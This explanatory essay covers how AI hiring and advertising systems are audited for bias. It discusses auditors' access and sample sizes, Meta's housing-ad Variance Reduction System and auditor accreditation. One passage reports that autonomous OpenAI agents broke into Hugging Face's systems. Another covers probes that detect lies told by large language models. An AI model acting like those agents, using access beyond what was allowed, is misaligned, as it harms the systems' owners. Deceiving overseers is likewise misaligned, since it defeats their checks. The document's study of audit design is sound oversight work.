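Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model and from testing it on more cases. They trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no predictions from artificial data, with gaps of varying size between two groups. They trained other models, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 test cases and the audited model's responses to them. Some probes saw only the yes-or-no answers, while others also saw the raw scores behind them or the activity in the model's inner layers.

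For all but the smaller probes, adding test cases cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Greater access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

The audited models had only five inputs, and the probes were trained on more than a thousand similar models whose true gaps were known. Auditors of a commercial résumé screener have no such set of models. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test access to the audited models' training data. Their result supports asking for more test cases before asking for model internals, at least when the aim is to measure a gap, but it doesn't establish how many cases a real audit needs.

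The result was very different in a second experiment, where the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Probes given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.50, however many cases they had. Adding the raw score and all the inner layers raised the average to about 0.69, which would still leave many false responses undetected.

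An auditor who suspects that a company has prepared special answers for the audit can send some of the same cases through an ordinary customer account and compare the results, because the company can't easily tailor its answers to an auditor it can't identify.

Model internals can also help to detect when a language model is lying, but the method works less well on unfamiliar types of lie. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained probes on one type of lie told by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the area under the curve averaged 0.99 on that type and 0.67 on types the probes weren't trained on. An auditor couldn't safely rely on such a detector to check a hiring model's explanations of its decisions.

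### The smallest gap an audit can detect

With 100 people in each group and selection rates near 50%, a measured gap has to reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. But if the true gap is exactly 14 points, chance will push the measured gap below that threshold about half the time. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap can only count on finding larger ones:

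smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

As in the z-test, r is the overall selection rate and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 needed for significance and the 0.84 needed for an 80% chance of detection. The table uses a selection rate of 50%.

| People in the larger group | People in the smaller group | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 19.8 points |
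| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1,900 | 100 | 14.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 14.0 points |

An audit's ability to detect a gap between two groups is limited mainly by the size of the smaller group. An audit of 1,900 white and 100 Black applicants is far less sensitive than an audit of 1,000 of each, and adding a million more white applicants would hardly help. Suppose that, in the long run, a system selects 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.80. With only 100 Black applicants, the audit would fail to find a statistically significant gap about half the time. To have an 80% chance of finding one, the auditor would need roughly 390 people in each group.

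An auditor who can query the system may need only time and computing power to run more test cases. Data on real applicants is harder to get. The auditor can wait for more people to apply or pool data from several jobs, but pooling can hide a gap between groups in one of those jobs. A company may therefore limit an audit more by refusing to release a few hundred more records from a minority group than by refusing to show its code.

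### Why companies limit access

Companies usually cite trade secrets and privacy when they refuse access. Both concerns have some basis, since a competitor could copy a model from its code or internals, and records of applicants contain personal information. Goyal and colleagues point out that query access alone can be enough to copy some of a model's abilities or extract parts of its training data.

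An auditor can sometimes get the necessary figures without taking the material away. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. Their paper covers the safety and security of the most capable AI systems rather than bias, but the conflict over confidentiality is much the same. The company could also run the auditor's code on its own records and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists.

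Another technique adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's details. The noise distorts figures for small groups the most. If it changes the number of people selected by 10, the selection rate moves by 10 percentage points in a group of 100 but by 0.1 points in a group of 10,000.

The auditor and the company can also bargain over access. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could instead offer more queries and more outcome records, which Goyal and colleagues' results suggest would be more useful than the internals for measuring a gap. This would be a poor trade if the auditor's main worry is that the company might falsify the answers.

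### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Most auditors with inside access get it through a contract with the company they audit. The company can use that contract to influence the findings without asking for favourable results.

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. They also say that other ways of paying auditors should be explored urgently. Even when a company pays the full fee before the findings, as pymetrics did, a commercial auditor can still be tempted to please a client who might come back next year. Alternatively, companies could pay into a common fund and a regulator could assign the auditors, though the regulator would need to know which auditors are competent.

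The questions an auditor is allowed to ask matter as much as the fee. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The incident had nothing to do with bias, but a bias auditor could face the same terms. An auditor limited to comparing men's and women's selection rates could make that comparison correctly without learning that the tool rejects most people over 50.

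A company that knows which test an auditor will run can tune its system to pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and change the scope when problems come up.

Under one proposal, companies could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. The public could receive a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, received the full one. Redaction protects trade secrets, but readers can't judge how much the missing information matters, as with the test scores that Upstart's monitor had to withhold.

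Uninvited auditors avoid these terms, but a company may block their accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith and follow established practices. This protection could be especially useful when a company has agreed to a narrow official audit and outsiders want to examine what the audit leaves out.

### Meta's housing advertisements

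Both an official reviewer and outside testers have examined Meta's housing advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook choose who can see an advertisement, but Meta's software selects who in that audience does see it. On 21 June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging among other things that this software relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, and the two sides settled the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the government's first case under the Act to challenge algorithmic bias.

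Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the Justice Department's page on the case, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Meta normally fills each advertising space through an automatic auction. The new system checks which groups have seen a housing advertisement, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to a benchmark.

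The benchmark is the make-up of the eligible audience, with each person weighted by how many advertisements of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. The settlement measures the distance from it as follows:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of the eligible audience − share of the advertisement's views|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men account for 40% of the views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and location, the method Upstart used.

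The targets specify what share of housing advertisements must stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. The table compares them with the results Meta reported for May to August 2024.

| Measure | Target, at least 300 views | Reported | Target, more than 1,000 views | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
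| Race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The consultancy Guidehouse checked these results. Meta proposed the firm, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays it. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirms that Meta met every target and reports no difference between Meta's figures and its own. But Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, so the match shows only that Meta did the arithmetic correctly.

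Guidehouse did test other parts of the process. It invented 10 million users and 10,000 advertisements, ran them through Meta's methods for sampling people and estimating race, and compared the results with its own. It found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, though it considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. It also recalculated the 2024 results as if every advertisement with doubtful data had failed. The lowest margin fell from 3.4 percentage points to 2.9, so Meta still passed.

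The Justice Department (2023) announced that Meta must provide any information needed to verify compliance, with a court to settle disputes. But Guidehouse used invented users because data on individual users was not available for the period, and Meta's user database doesn't record race. The right to information is of limited use if the company has designed its system not to keep that information.

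Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) called Guidehouse's first report confirming compliance "another step to help advance fairness and equity in our ads system". The targets don't cover how many people see an advertisement or what it costs, and Guidehouse received no data on costs.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested both as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which turns the new system on, and once without the label. They used advertisements for other things, such as hair products, golf and college courses, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex, with each advertisement running for a day on a budget of $20.

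The system reduced variance. By race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. By sex, it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system. But with the system, advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. The audience became more balanced partly because fewer people from the favoured group saw the advertisement, which did not benefit the other group.

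The evidence on reach and cost is stronger than the evidence on variance. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of advertisements that had run with the system on. This method assumes the system works on average, and it makes those advertisements look closer to the target. The cost and reach figures don't depend on the benchmark, though each pair used two different random audiences, which may have faced different competition from other advertisers.

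Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which have no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, much closer to the 60% to 65% without the system. They tested only this advertisement, on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that Meta applied the system less strictly where nobody was checking.

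Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the targets themselves:

- The targets count views instead of people. Showing an advertisement once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.
- Every advertisement above the minimum counts equally, however many people see it. Meta may let 19% of the larger advertisements miss the 10% target for race. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. There is no evidence that Meta exempts its largest housing advertisements, but it could do so and still comply.

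The higher costs were avoidable. When the researchers split the same $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Ordinary advertisers often don't know their audience's race, but Meta could split the budget using the race estimates it already makes.

Guidehouse did the job the settlement gave it. The outsiders could add a lot because they chose their own questions, and they needed little money and no permission. But they could test only their own advertisements, whereas Guidehouse had figures for every housing advertisement above the minimum size. The settlement's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

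### Standards for auditors

AI auditors generally don't need a licence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that formal ways of training and accrediting auditors are only beginning to develop. Buyers therefore have little except reputation to judge an auditor by, and an auditor who miscalculates impact ratios may face no consequences.

In financial auditing, companies also pay their own auditors, but in the United States a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose several grades of certificate and specialist endorsements. Many of them work for organisations that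 assess AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger role for such assessments, though stricter supervision would also apply to their own work.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against that standard. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government concentrates on individual auditors, and plans a code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards professional certification.

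A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI and doesn't establish that any particular product treats groups equally. A company could have a written policy on bias, trained staff and a record of every test, and still sell a résumé screener with an impact ratio of 0.6. Its policy might set a lax threshold, or its tests might use people unlike the real applicants. An employer considering a certified company's product should still ask for selection rates and head counts.

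Kim and colleagues think an assessment should cover both how a company builds a system and what results the system produces, because neither is enough on its own. Good results this year may not last if nobody is responsible for checking them next year. They assume that better processes tend to lead to better systems, but acknowledge that their work doesn't test this.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) explain in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that aerospace auditors must be independent, follow a set standard, and test at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement for the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. By the same reasoning, a claim that a hiring process is fair needs evidence from the whole process, including the employer's cut-off scores and the recruiters' decisions, not just a test of the model.

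AI auditing may not be ready for such strict rules. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 publications on auditing AI as part of a larger system, and about two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one. If the methods are unsettled, an accreditation body could be testing whether auditors follow a procedure that doesn't work well. The body could start with basics that are clear, such as calculating ratios correctly, reporting missing data and stating the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

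Requiring accreditation for all testing of AI systems would also do harm. Academics and journalists have carried out many of the most revealing audits, and few of them would pay for a certificate. Lawmakers could require accreditation for the audits that companies must buy and leave everyone else free to test.
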